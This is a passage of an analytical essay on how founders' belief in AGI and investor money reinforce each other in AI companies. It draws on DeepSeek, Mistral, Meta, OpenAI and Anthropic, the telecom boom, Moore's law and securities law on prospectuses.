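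Yu asked Liang whether a hedge fund that talks about AI is hyping it to draw attention to its other business, a suspicion much like the critics'. Liang answered that the fund no longer raised much money from the public. She also asked how to tell believers in AI from speculators. He said believers were there before the excitement and will be there after it, and they buy chips in bulk instead of renting them for a short time. The test is sensible, but it favored Liang, who already had ten thousand chips when he proposed it.

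A year later, in an interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang called AGI the company's ultimate goal and said it might take two, five or ten years. He had no short-term plans to raise money. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said, adding that the real obstacle was the American ban on exports of advanced chips.

Pressure from regulators might well explain why High-Flyer announced an AI project in 2023, but it doesn't explain the chips the firm bought in 2021. A separate article in Fortune (2025) reports that regulators had been squeezing China's algorithmic traders, and it describes High-Flyer's move into AI as a pivot towards something the government wanted. A trading firm also has ordinary uses for chips, but Liang told Yu that trading alone would have needed only a few.

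DeepSeek first took outside money in June 2026. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that it raised around 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 400 billion yuan ($59.2 billion). Liang supplied around 20 billion yuan himself. The internet company Tencent put in 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion, according to the Chinese technology outlet Guiji Guancha Pro (2026). Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise* reports that most outside backers had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages and leave their money there for five years. Jiang's source says that Liang repeatedly reminded investors of the AGI goal and told them that DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent.

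A transcript that seemed to come from Liang's meeting with investors appeared online in July, and Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek put off signing the agreements for its second round, partly because the leak had annoyed him. DeepSeek later went back to the investors and raised about 100 billion yuan, twice its original target, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026) reports that Liang's stake has since fallen to 67.4% and that DeepSeek is preparing for a possible stock market listing in 2027.

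Cost probably explains the change. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts quoted in NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To Raise Over $12 Billion In Tencent-Backed Funding* (2026) think the rising price of developing and running models forced DeepSeek to seek outside capital. It plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's best AI chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, far more than the 10,000 that a hedge fund could buy for itself. According to minutes of the investor meeting reported in Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, Liang attributes the whole gap between Chinese and American AI to computing power, though neither he nor DeepSeek has confirmed that the minutes are genuine.

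The conviction account fits this history well. A believer with money would be expected to spend his own first and turn to other people's when it was no longer enough, which is what Liang did. The capital account does not easily explain the three years from 2023 to 2026. If people talk about AGI mainly because it raises money, Liang should have lost interest in AGI once venture capitalists turned out to be a bad match. A defender of the account could reply that AGI talk also attracts staff, and Liang did tell his interviewer in 2024 that the hardest problems attract the best people. Or he may have been building a reputation to sell later, but by that reasoning any conviction could be preparation for a fundraising round.

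If the reinforcement account is right, Liang's belief should have grown as the money came in. There is little sign that it did, since his stated aim in 2026 is almost word for word his aim in 2023. The account fits the investors better. After DeepSeek's latest model did well, they offered far more than the company had asked for, so a better model did make them more confident.

The leaked minutes also bear on the critics' claim that warnings of catastrophe help companies sell shares. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, a close reading of the minutes, finds that Liang called AGI the company's "main quest" but that nobody mentioned its dangers in four hours. If the minutes are genuine, he has raised some 150 billion yuan, including 20 billion of his own, while promising investors AGI without warning them that it might kill them.

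### Mistral, which raised money without AGI

Arthur Mensch, a former DeepMind researcher, founded Mistral in Paris in the spring of 2023 with two researchers from Meta. Within weeks, and with no product, the company had raised €105 million. It raised €385 million that December, €600 million in June 2024 and €1.7 billion in September 2025. In the last of these rounds, investors valued Mistral at €11.7 billion, and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, supplied most of the money. Mensch told the *New York Times* in April 2024 that the rhetoric of AGI was about creating God, and that as an atheist he didn't believe in it. He pitched Mistral as a European supplier of efficient models that customers could adapt and run themselves.

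Mistral shows that a founder can raise his first billions while making fun of AGI, but not that he could have raised a hundred billion that way. Anthropic closed a $13 billion round in the same month as Mistral's €1.7 billion round. The capital account predicts this kind of gap, but Anthropic's much higher sales would also explain it.

Mistral hasn't tried to outspend everyone else, which is what the conviction account predicts of someone who doesn't expect AGI. This is weak evidence for the account, because a company with less money can't outspend its rivals whatever its chief executive thinks. On the reinforcement account, the loop between belief and capital never started at Mistral because one of them was missing, and the record doesn't show which was missing first. Mensch may also object mainly to the religious tone of the AGI companies, and he could find the word "AGI" ridiculous while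 still expecting AI to do most office work.

### Meta, which converted late

Meta has had an AI research lab since 2013, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was not an early believer in AGI. He failed to buy DeepMind in 2014 because Hassabis thought he didn't see how important AI was. Asked in 2016 whether the fear of AI taking over was valid or hysterical, he said it was "more hysterical". In January 2024 he announced that Meta would try to build general intelligence and would own 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of the year. He told The Verge that the products he wanted to build required general intelligence, and that many of the best researchers want to work on the more ambitious problems. In mid-2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and put Scale's founder in charge of a new group for building superintelligence.

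Meta's advertising business paid for nearly all of this. The company spent about $72 billion on data centres and other equipment in 2025, and it began to borrow on a comparable scale only that year, with a $30 billion bond sale in October. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, so he doesn't need to win over shareholders with a story either. They seemed unconvinced by this one in April 2024, when Meta's shares fell by more than 10% in a day after it raised its spending plans.

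If companies talked about AGI only to raise money, a company that wasn't raising any wouldn't talk about it, but Meta does. Zuckerberg's remark about researchers suggests that the talk also helps with hiring, since by 2024 the people he wanted had offers from rival labs that were promising to build AGI. He may also have come to believe in AGI when the evidence changed, and ChatGPT was a good reason to change his mind. But ChatGPT also showed that a competitor had a product that might take his users. Either belief in AGI or fear of losing users would have led him to buy the same chips, so the purchase doesn't show which motive he had.

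The reinforcement account fits this case best, provided that investment in one company can change the goals of another. Outside investors funded OpenAI, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Meta, which had shown little interest in AGI, then adopted it as a goal and spent tens of billions of dollars of its own money. It may not matter whether Zuckerberg believes in AGI, because a company can join the race without believing that AGI is achievable.

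### How far three companies can take us

DeepSeek, Mistral and Meta are a poor sample, chosen because journalists already contrast them with OpenAI and because each is large enough that there is a dated record of what its leader said. They differ from the American start-ups in country, size and line of business as well as in belief, and any of those differences could explain the contrast. DeepSeek is the most useful case, but it depends a good deal on one unusual man who owned a hedge fund. A lab run by someone with the same convictions and no fortune would have had to persuade venture capitalists or close.

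We know very little about most of the failed companies whose founders believed in AGI. Around 2000 Legg worked for one of them, Webmind, a New York start-up whose founder, Ben Goertzel, wanted to build a general intelligence. It went bankrupt in 2001. Without a count of such companies, we can't tell what share of believers investors picked, or whether the founders who failed believed any less than the ones who succeeded.

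## How can sincere belief and investor money strengthen each other and speed up a race?

DeepMind's founders believed in AGI before many people would pay for it, and Meta took up the goal only after other companies' money had produced ChatGPT. The reinforcement account connects cases like these in a loop, and some investors describe their own industry in much the same way. Foundation Capital's *Narrative power in the AI era*, an essay by an investor at a venture capital firm, calls story, capability and capital a "self-reinforcing flywheel" and treats OpenAI as the clearest case. A flywheel is only an image, though. A real loop needs particular steps, and the evidence for some of them is much better than for others. There are six:

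1. Investors fund founders who believe in AGI more readily than founders who don't.
2. Sincere people are more persuasive when they ask for money.
3. People come to believe what it pays them to believe.
4. Money raised on a promise binds the lab to the timetable it promised.
5. Spending produces better models, which seem to confirm the belief.
6. One lab's fundraising both persuades and frightens its rivals.

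### Investors pick believers

Foundation Capital writes that "the most expansive visions draw the most money". If that is right, each funding round filters the founders. To illustrate how strong the filter can be, suppose 100,000 people want to found an AI company and 10% of them believe AGI is coming. In each round, investors fund 20% of the believers and 5% of everyone else.

| | Believers | Others | Believers' share |
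|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10,000 | 90,000 | 10% |
| After one round | 2,000 | 4,500 | 31% |
| After two rounds | 400 | 225 | 64% |
| After three rounds | 80 | 11 | 88% |

Nobody in this example lies or changes their mind. Someone who interviewed the 91 founders left at the end would correctly find nearly all of them sincere about AGI. But 9,920 equally sincere believers dropped out, so sincerity alone doesn't explain why these people lead the field. The investors' preference explains why believers are so common at the top, and it would produce the same table if every believer were wrong about AGI.

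The result depends on how strongly investors prefer believers. If they funded 10% of believers in each round instead of 20%, believers would make up 47% of the founders left after three rounds. The preference probably weakens in later rounds, when investors can look at sales. It also varies between investors. Peter Thiel backed DeepMind's plan to build AGI, while the venture capitalists who met Liang Wenfeng declined to fund his.

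### Belief that pays

An investor can't see what a founder believes, only how she talks about it, so a founder who believes her own story has an advantage. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) argue in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. Someone who believes what she says shows none of the signs of lying and doesn't have to make the mental effort it requires.

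The evolutionary part of this is hard to test, but *Mindful Economics* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) describes an experiment on the persuasive part. Schwardmann and van der Weele gave people a mentally demanding task and told some of them in advance that they could later earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had scored high. Those people became 50% more overconfident about their results and responded less to accurate feedback. Their overconfidence helped them persuade others, because the people they talked to rated them more highly.

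In 2019, Sam Altman told a laughing audience that he really did believe OpenAI would ask its AI how to make money. His remark looks like this kind of persuasion. OpenAI then had almost nothing to show investors except its leaders' conviction. Investors today can read the accounts, so a founder's manner should matter less.

The experiment also suggests that the prospect of persuading someone can create the belief. Bénabou and Tirole call beliefs of this kind motivated. People value some beliefs for being comforting or useful, and give up some accuracy to keep them. They usually do this without deciding to lie to themselves, by avoiding sources of bad news, discounting the bad news that reaches them, and accepting good news more or less at face value.

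Babcock and colleagues gave pairs of people the same file from a lawsuit over a traffic accident. One acted for the plaintiff and the other for the defendant, and both earned money for correctly predicting the judge's award. When people learned their role before reading the file, their predictions were far apart and negotiations often broke down. When they learned it afterwards, the gap was much smaller. Knowing their side while reading changed how they interpreted the evidence, even though they were paid to be accurate. If this carries over to AI, a researcher who joins a lab and then studies the case for AGI will probably find it stronger than if she had studied it before joining.

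None of these people worked in AI, and their stakes were small. A study of a whole industry is a closer comparison. Cheng, Raina and Xiong looked at the homes bought by 400 managers who packaged mortgages for Wall Street, and compared them with those bought by lawyers and by financial analysts who didn't specialise in property. The mortgage managers were more likely to buy a house, or a bigger one, at the peak of the bubble. They were slower to sell when prices fell, and they earned worse returns. If they had known it was a bubble, they would have kept their own money out of it. The study gives some reason to doubt critics who suppose that AI insiders privately know better.

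Intelligence doesn't seem to protect people from self-serving errors. In work by Kahan that Bénabou and Tirole cite, people who scored highest on tests of reasoning and numeracy made fewer such errors on neutral questions, but more on politically charged ones such as climate change.

Motivated belief is one possible explanation for Altman's growing optimism between 2015 and 2023, but his public statements can't confirm it. The theory makes a more useful prediction about employees. The more someone has tied up in an asset she can't sell, such as shares in a private lab, the stronger her motive to believe in its future. A stock market listing should therefore make employees slightly more realistic about AGI once they are free to sell.

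### What money does inside a lab

Van Lente's central claim in *Promising technology* (1993) is that promises about a technology shape its development by turning into requirements. A company first says that something could be done. Once other people have put money, careers and plans into it, the company has to do it. One of his cases is the international race to build high-definition television.

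A lab that raises money by predicting much more capable models uses that money, and the expectation of more, to reserve chips and electricity years ahead. Anthropic's $900.9 billion of spending commitments are an extreme case. The company can pay for them only if its revenue keeps growing very quickly, so it needs better models at regular intervals. A leader who privately came to think that AGI was thirty years away could not easily slow down, because the company would still owe the same payments on the same dates. Funding terms can ease this pressure. DeepSeek's outside backers agreed to leave their money in for five years, which gives Liang more time to deliver.

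Commitments can also strengthen belief. According to Bénabou and Tirole, someone who has sunk a lot into an asset has a strong reason to persuade herself that it will be valuable. Once persuaded, she invests more, which gives her still more reason to believe.

Spending on AI also has real results, so the belief behind it is not simply a delusion. More computing power has produced better models, much as scaling research predicted in 2020. These improvements give researchers good reason to become more confident in scaling, but they are weaker evidence that AGI is near, which is a much larger claim.

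People are likely to make that mistake if they absorb good news more readily than bad. Bénabou and Tirole report a study in which Wiswall and Zafar asked students to predict their own future earnings, then told them what graduates in different subjects earned. Students who had guessed $1,000 too low raised their forecast by $347, while those who had guessed $1,000 too high lowered theirs by only $159. If people in an AI lab reacted to news about AI in the same proportions, one encouraging result and one equally discouraging one would leave them more optimistic than before, and several years of mixed evidence could make them very confident.

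Foundation Capital's essay is generous in counting the AI results of 2025, including gold-medal performances at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as AGI "by any reasonable definition". Under the explicit definition written by Hendrycks and colleagues, that year's GPT-5 scored 57%. According to the essay, the labs then began to talk about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people, because it has no upper limit. It can therefore justify investment indefinitely, even after AGI is reached.

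### What a rival's money does

When a lab announces a large funding round, its rivals learn that well-informed people were willing to fund its plans and that it will soon have many more chips. This gives them reason to become more convinced that AGI is achievable and more afraid of losing. OpenAI's 2024 account of its history shows the stronger conviction, since it presents other companies' spending as proof of what the mission would take. Meta's purchase of 350,000 chips looks more like a response to the fear of losing.

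Rivals can easily overestimate how much a funding round proves. Bénabou and Tirole describe correlational neglect, in which people treat reports from the same sources as independent. AI investors talk to each other, read the same essays and often back several labs. Nvidia has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so its two investments are closer to one opinion than two. It also sells chips to the industry, so it profits from the race whichever lab wins. If Anthropic's leaders took Nvidia's stake in OpenAI as fresh confirmation of AGI, they would be counting their own shareholder's view twice.

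Competition also affects what companies promise. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) explains that intense competition pushes rivals to stake out positions further and further in the future that others have not yet taken. Foundation Capital describes a similar pattern in June 2025, when Meta set up its superintelligence group and Altman wrote that OpenAI was "before anything else" a superintelligence research company. Both companies could have done this without learning anything new about superintelligence that month.

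Bénabou and Tirole give a reason why doubts may spread less easily between rivals than confidence. Suppose a boom is heading for a crash, and everyone who keeps investing makes the crash worse. The more others invest, the more painful it is for any one participant to admit what is coming, so denial spreads. They call this "Mutually Assured Delusion". It is most likely where people share a fate and have few ways out, and where disaster would be rare but severe. AI companies share suppliers and shareholders, so these conditions roughly hold. But the mechanism begins with bad news, and critics still have to show that the labs have any to deny.

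### Why nobody can divide the credit

If belief and money both drive the race, the question of how much each contributes usually has no answer. Suppose a lab trains a frontier model only if its founders expect AGI and investors give them billions of dollars. Without either the belief or the money, the model would not be trained, so by this test each factor accounts for 100% of the result, and the shares add up to 200%. Their contributions can't be separated, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided into a part due to its width and a part due to its height.

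We can sometimes attribute a difference between labs, or a change in one lab over time, mainly to belief or to money. DeepSeek's stated aim hardly changed between 2023 and 2026, while its plans grew from about 10,000 chips to at least 160,000, so a change in belief can't explain much of the growth. When two founders have the same access to money and only one builds a frontier lab, belief is a plausible explanation. Even if money explains most of the differences between labs in a given year, it may not be the main reason there is a race at all.

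### What the loop adds to ordinary competition

Companies in many industries race each other because they fear losing customers, without any theory about the future of intelligence. That fear probably explains much of what AI companies do too. If it explained everything, we wouldn't need a feedback loop between belief and investment to account for the race.

Ordinary competition only partly explains spending far ahead of revenue. Businesses often lose money for years to win a market, as Uber did, but they can usually point to customers or to a similar business that succeeded. In 2019 OpenAI had neither, and its leaders already thought they needed billions. Belief in AGI took the place of that evidence, and the models built with the money made the next round of funding easier to raise. This loop explains less about 2026, because anyone can now extrapolate from Anthropic's sales, and an investor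 might fund its future chips without having any opinion about AGI.

AI companies' refusal to stop unless their rivals do is harder to explain as ordinary competition. A company that cared only about profit, and thought its next product would probably cause a disaster, would gladly let a competitor build it and take the losses. A leader who distrusts the other companies, and expects the first to reach AGI to hold enormous power, would continue even at a loss. Investors would encourage this because they invested in the company so that it would lead.

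In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published papers calling for a global slowdown. Within the same fortnight both released their most powerful models to date and filed confidential papers for a stock market listing, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*. Stan treats this as a contradiction. It would be one if the companies had promised to slow down by themselves, but each had asked for everyone to slow down together, which is what a frightened competitor would ask for. It is also a cheap thing to ask for if nobody expects to get it. (Both companies did pause some of their own work later in the year.)

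### Moore's law, a forecast that became a target

Sociologists of expectations study how forecasts affect the present, whether or not they come true. Brown and Michael describe people using the future to "marshal resources, coordinate activities and manage uncertainty", especially when a technology has no product yet. Their example is the transplantation of animal organs into people. A better-known example is the semiconductor industry, where the forecast came true.

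In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. Computer History Museum's *1965* calls Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy, because engineers treated each doubling as a deadline. Moore came to think that it "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress" (quoted in van Gerven, *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*).

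Moore's Law worked by coordinating companies. Making a chip takes materials, machines and designs from many firms that depend on each other but can't see each other's plans. A maker of chip-making machines doesn't want to have them ready two years early or late. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* explains that a shared target lets each firm know what to aim for, and the industry wrote the target into an official roadmap.

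According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), Moore designed his law partly to sell chips and beat competitors. Intel could keep to it only if its suppliers kept up, so he and his closest associates promoted it heavily. A critic in 1970 could have rightly said that the forecast served Moore's company, but that would not have shown whether the forecast was correct.

AI companies could bring about their own forecasts in the same way. If chipmakers, power companies and builders all expect much larger models, they will build what those models need. But this shows only that expectations can produce computing power. Moore's law gave engineers a target they could count, and nobody can write a similar roadmap for AGI because people don't agree on what it is or which steps remain.

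Expectations may also get too much credit for Moore's law, since chips might have improved nearly as fast without a famous prediction to follow. Van Gerven raises the possibility that the trend was inevitable, and Mollick (2006) thinks glowing accounts of the law fit badly with its actual performance.

### The telecom boom, a forecast that produced a glut

In the late 1990s, people in the American telecommunications industry often said that internet traffic was doubling every three months, or every 100 days. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T's research laboratories, checked the claim and reported in *Internet growth* that traffic had grown that fast for a short time in 1995 and 1996, but from 1997 was doubling only about once a year.

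Simple arithmetic should have discredited the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. At that rate, traffic would have grown sixteenfold each year, or about 17 million times between the end of 1994 and the end of 2000. Even with a generous estimate of 500 million internet users, each would have needed about 1.5 million bits per second of traffic, day and night. Most had modems that could carry 28,000 bits per second and used them for less than an hour a day.

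The story survived because it was useful. The head of Level 3, a company that sold network capacity, cited it to financial analysts as proof that the supply of fibre couldn't catch up with demand. Odlyzko thinks it also encouraged the wider rush into internet companies, because the first company into a market growing sixteenfold a year might be impossible to beat, and so worth any price. People use similar reasoning about the first company to build AGI.

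The claim was partly true during the brief spurt of 1995 and 1996, and a confusion helped it spread. Executives at UUNet, a large internet carrier, talked about doubling every 100 days. Odlyzko (2010), in *off-topic*, a discussion on a mailing list for network engineers, points out that for most of the period they meant the capacity of their own network, not traffic on the whole internet. The press and public missed the difference. Odlyzko also notes that the US Department of Commerce repeated the claim about internet traffic in an April 1998 paper.

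Odlyzko asked the engineers on the list what they had believed at the time. Those who had arrived late in the boom, or had worked for small companies with exploding traffic, mostly took the claim about UUNet's growth seriously. By the late 1990s the veterans were fairly certain that neither UUNet's traffic nor its capacity was growing that fast, but they said nothing in public. Some felt it would be disloyal to contradict a colleague in front of outsiders, and the story also helped them win money from their own managers. Odlyzko writes that "Few people were lying, but many had incentives to maintain delusions" in a similar case, where network engineers won money for upgrades by quoting peak-hour figures from one crucial link while top managers believed that congestion was the rule.

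He also remembers a meeting at AT&T in late 2000. The company's internet unit had been telling customers that internet traffic was growing tenfold each year. He showed its staff that traffic was only doubling. This was good news, because AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold, so its market share was rising instead of collapsing. Many of them looked disappointed. They had believed in the internet dream, and the false figure had both supported that belief and given them a good argument for a bigger budget, because it made AT&T appear to be falling behind.

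*Bubbles, gullibility, and other challenges for economics, psychology, sociology, and information sciences* (Odlyzko, 2010) names gullibility as the main cause of bubbles. This record makes that explanation only partly convincing. Investors were gullible, but many experienced engineers weren't, and their silence did a lot of damage.

Odlyzko put the cost of unnecessary networks at $150 billion in the United States and $50 billion elsewhere, an estimate that TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) repeats from *The Economist*. Realistic forecasts didn't protect companies either. Global Crossing, which laid undersea cables, correctly planned on traffic doubling once a year, but competitors who believed the myth of faster growth built cables too, and the extra competition ruined it.

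AI differs from the telecom boom in at least one important way. Telecom companies were building for traffic that didn't exist, and their own engineers could see that. AI companies have fast-growing sales, and Anthropic has reported its own in a prospectus, where false statements carry legal liability. The comparison is stronger for future sales. During the telecom boom, two years of real growth persuaded people that it would continue for ten, and a few years of extraordinary AI revenue could persuade people in the same way.

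A crash wouldn't show that AGI was a fantasy. Internet traffic doubling every year was still unprecedented, and Foundation Capital notes that after the dot-com crash, Google and Amazon delivered much of what the boom had promised. Investors could lose everything because they were wrong about the date, even if the founders were right about the technology.

### What would break the loop

The cycle between belief and investment would break most directly if more spending stopped producing better models. If a lab spent ten times as much on a new model and customers couldn't tell the difference, the spending would no longer confirm the belief. Founders would probably be slow to accept this, for the reasons Bénabou and Tirole give. Investors who still had money to commit would react faster than those who had already invested theirs. Brown and Michael note that failed expectations in biotechnology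 severely damaged the credibility of whole professions and industries, so one lab's failure might hurt labs that had promised less.

Funding could fall while the models were still improving. Higher interest rates, a badly received stock market listing or disappointing sales would make it harder to pay for the next model, and without that model there would be less evidence to support anyone's belief in AGI. Some people would still believe. DeepMind's founders believed in AGI when there was very little money for it, and people like them would probably keep working on a much smaller scale.

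Better measurement might help if the growth claims are exaggerated, though the telecom boom is a discouraging precedent. According to Odlyzko, there was always plenty of evidence that traffic was growing more slowly than claimed, and most people believed the claims anyway. For AI companies, audited accounts and independent model tests would at least make exaggeration harder. If the claims are accurate, the same measurements would speed up the race.

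Dissenters inside the labs could also help. Bénabou and Tirole argue that a group benefits from people who tell it unpleasant truths but turns on them once things go badly, particularly if it has already invested heavily. The group therefore has to protect dissenters in advance, as constitutions protect free speech. The telecom engineers who kept quiet had no such protection, though most seem to have worried more about manners and budgets than about their jobs.

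If one founder lost faith, little would probably change. In the invented example, 79 other believers would remain at the top, and thousands more would take the money. If one lab stopped, its rivals would still fear each other. An enforceable agreement among the leading labs to slow down together would remove much of that fear, and someone who sincerely believes AGI is dangerous would have good reason to sign it.

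The loop could also end because the companies succeed, since a lab that pays for its chips out of its own sales doesn't need to persuade investors. Meta already works roughly this way, and Anthropic may soon be able to. The race would then continue with much less outside money, driven by customers, rivals and whatever the leaders still believed.

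## What have AI companies told investors about AGI?

If founders' belief in AGI attracts money, it does so partly through what they tell investors, mostly in private. A few documents have become public, covering the seven years in which OpenAI and Anthropic went from asking for millions of dollars to asking for tens of billions. The documents differ in how much the companies promise about AGI and in how easily a disappointed investor could sue over those promises.

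### OpenAI's terms of 2019

In March 2019 OpenAI set up the for-profit arm that took its first outside investment. It capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their money and promised anything beyond that to the nonprofit. It warned them that they could lose everything and that its duty to the mission came before any duty to make a profit. OpenAI also advised them to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world".

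The warning about losses is ordinary, since anyone who invests privately in a young company signs something similar. The remark about money is stranger because it raises the possibility that investors' profits might one day be worthless. Someone who believed in AGI would have a reason to write it, but so would a good salesman, because it makes the company sound more important than any other start-up and an investor who finds it eccentric loses nothing by signing.

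The cap also limited investors less than it seems to. An investor who put in $10 million could still get $1 billion back, which isn't much like a donation, and the limit would matter only if OpenAI became enormously valuable. But OpenAI did ask investors for a real concession by putting its mission ahead of profit. Investors who later wanted it to sell more and worry less would have had little ground for complaint, which should have put off some people who only wanted a return. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025.

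### The AGI clause

Microsoft accepted an unusual condition when it first invested in OpenAI, putting in $1 billion in July 2019. Its licence covered only the technology OpenAI developed before AGI, and OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when AGI had arrived. Microsoft presumably thought AGI was a long way off or that it could renegotiate before then, since otherwise it would have been paying for a licence that would soon stop covering OpenAI's new technology.

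The charter defines AGI as a system that beats people at most paid work, which was too vague for a contract of this size. The Information reported in December 2024 that the $100 billion definition critics cite dates from 2023, and that the figure was roughly the maximum profit owed to OpenAI's earliest investors. OpenAI would have reached AGI once its systems were capable of earning that much, so a dull product that every office had to buy could count, while a system that outperformed every scientist but earned nothing would not. The definition also protected Microsoft, which could lose its rights only once OpenAI was able to pay its early backers in full.

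In February 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a company declaring it had reached AGI was "nonsensical benchmark hacking". The October 2025 restructuring took the decision on whether OpenAI had reached AGI away from its board and required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run until 2032 and include models built after AGI, but OpenAI would stop sharing its revenue with Microsoft once the panel had verified AGI. In April 2026 the companies agreed that the payments would instead continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, whatever progress OpenAI's technology made.

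So the clause lost its force as AGI came to look more likely. In 2019 it was easy for both companies to make a contract depend on AGI, because neither had to plan for it. By 2025 they might have had to settle whether AGI had been reached, with billions of dollars a year depending on the answer. The long negotiation shows that both companies took the possibility of a declaration seriously, but not that they expected AGI, since a premature declaration would have hurt Microsoft as much as a correct one.

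### Anthropic's pitch of 2023

In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on documents Anthropic was using to raise as much as $5 billion over two years. Anthropic planned a model ten times as capable as the best AI of the day, which it expected to cost $1 billion over eighteen months. It told investors that such models could "begin to automate large portions of the economy" and that it believed the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up".

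That last claim is an excellent sales pitch because it implies that the winners will be decided within about three years and will keep their lead, so investors who wait for more evidence will miss out. Someone who thought that a good enough model could help build the next one would also believe it, and several of Anthropic's founders had helped write the 2020 paper on scaling. Anthropic would have made the same pitch whether or not it believed the claim.

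Anthropic's case for safety led to the same request. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, published that July, describes the company's view that it could not lead on safety through theory and white papers alone and had to build advanced models itself. Investors who accepted this view also had to accept the cost of building those models. But caution was not obviously attractive to investors. Hobart (2026), in *Understanding Anthropic*, an issue of his newsletter on finance and technology, recalls that it took him a while to take the company seriously as a business because it seemed to be a more cautious, less commercial version of OpenAI.

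### What changes when the public can buy

OpenAI and Anthropic made all these claims to private investors. In the United States, a private investor who feels deceived usually has to sue for fraud. The investor must show that he relied on a statement and that the seller knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true, which is hard to do with a forecast.

The rules are much stricter when a company first sells shares to the public. It must file a registration statement on Form S-1, which contains the prospectus. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, a buyer can sue if the statement contained an important falsehood or misled readers by leaving out an important fact. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors, the officers who signed the statement and the banks that sold the shares are also liable, unless they can show that they investigated properly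 and had good reason to believe what it said. If a buyer paid $100 for a share that is worth $40 at the time of the suit, the buyer can claim up to $60, minus any part of the drop that the company can show had other causes.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does not vouch for any of these statements. Anthropic had to print on the cover of its prospectus that the SEC had not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

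A 1995 federal law protects companies' forecasts if they are labeled as forecasts and carry meaningful warnings, or if nobody can prove that the speaker knew they were false. The law excludes initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company sells shares to the public for the first time. A company going public has no history of public reports that buyers can check its forecasts against. It must rely on an older rule made by judges, under which a specific warning printed alongside a forecast can keep the forecast from being misleading.

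The SEC requires companies to list what could go wrong in a section called "risk factors" and discourages generic entries. But a company may be sued for leaving out a risk and not for listing too many, so lawyers list every risk they can think of, often in wording copied from earlier filings.

Securities law comes closest to testing sincerity in its rule on statements of belief. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sentence beginning "we believe" can be false if the company doesn't believe it, and can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for the belief. In principle, a court could ask whether Anthropic's founders believe what they wrote about AI. In practice, courts are strict about specific claims, such as last quarter's revenue, but dismiss most grand, vague statements as salesmanship that no sensible investor relies on. The law is therefore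 least helpful with the claims whose sincerity people dispute.

Companies are nevertheless careful from the moment they start the process. Anthropic's announcement on 1 June 2026 that it had submitted a confidential draft was two short paragraphs long and didn't mention AI. It was issued under a rule that allows little beyond the bare facts.

### The founders' letter and the $40 trillion market

Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, opens with a letter from the seven founders, who ask buyers not to see the purchase in "purely transactional terms". "To build AI is to harness cognition itself", they write in a passage quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, adding that anything so powerful can do harm as well as good. Anthropic's website for the offering features a more cheerful passage from the letter, which begins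 "We believe that AI is one of the most consequential technologies in human history" and goes on to mention cures for major diseases.

The request by Anthropic's founders resembles OpenAI's "spirit of a donation" language but is much more modest. OpenAI told its investors that they might get nothing back and that its mission would come before their returns if the two conflicted. Anthropic's founders ask only for an attitude, in a letter at the front of a document full of reasons to expect a profit. Public benefit corporations must by law weigh their purpose against shareholders' returns, so the letter has some substance, but buyers could ignore it and still want the shares.

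Founders' letters also have conventions, such as saying that the company is unusual. Google's founders wrote in 2004 that theirs was not a conventional company, and Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2012 that Facebook "was not originally created to be a company". Anthropic describes its approach as different "from that of a typical company". In his Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), Hiltzik counts 42 uses of the capitalised term "Company Purpose" in Anthropic's prospectus and quotes its disclaimer: "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose". He thinks the filing is more aspirational than most but otherwise typical.

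The founders name four kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control, economic disruption and abuse by authoritarian governments. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026) points out that the warning about surveillance states is close to the sales pitch. One page earlier, the founders offer AI to governments as a way to "build technological state capacity" and list intelligence collection among the areas where they already work with the United States and its allies. Together, the two passages describe to investors a product that is both dangerous and in demand. They are consistent if one trusts the United States and its allies, as the founders say they do.

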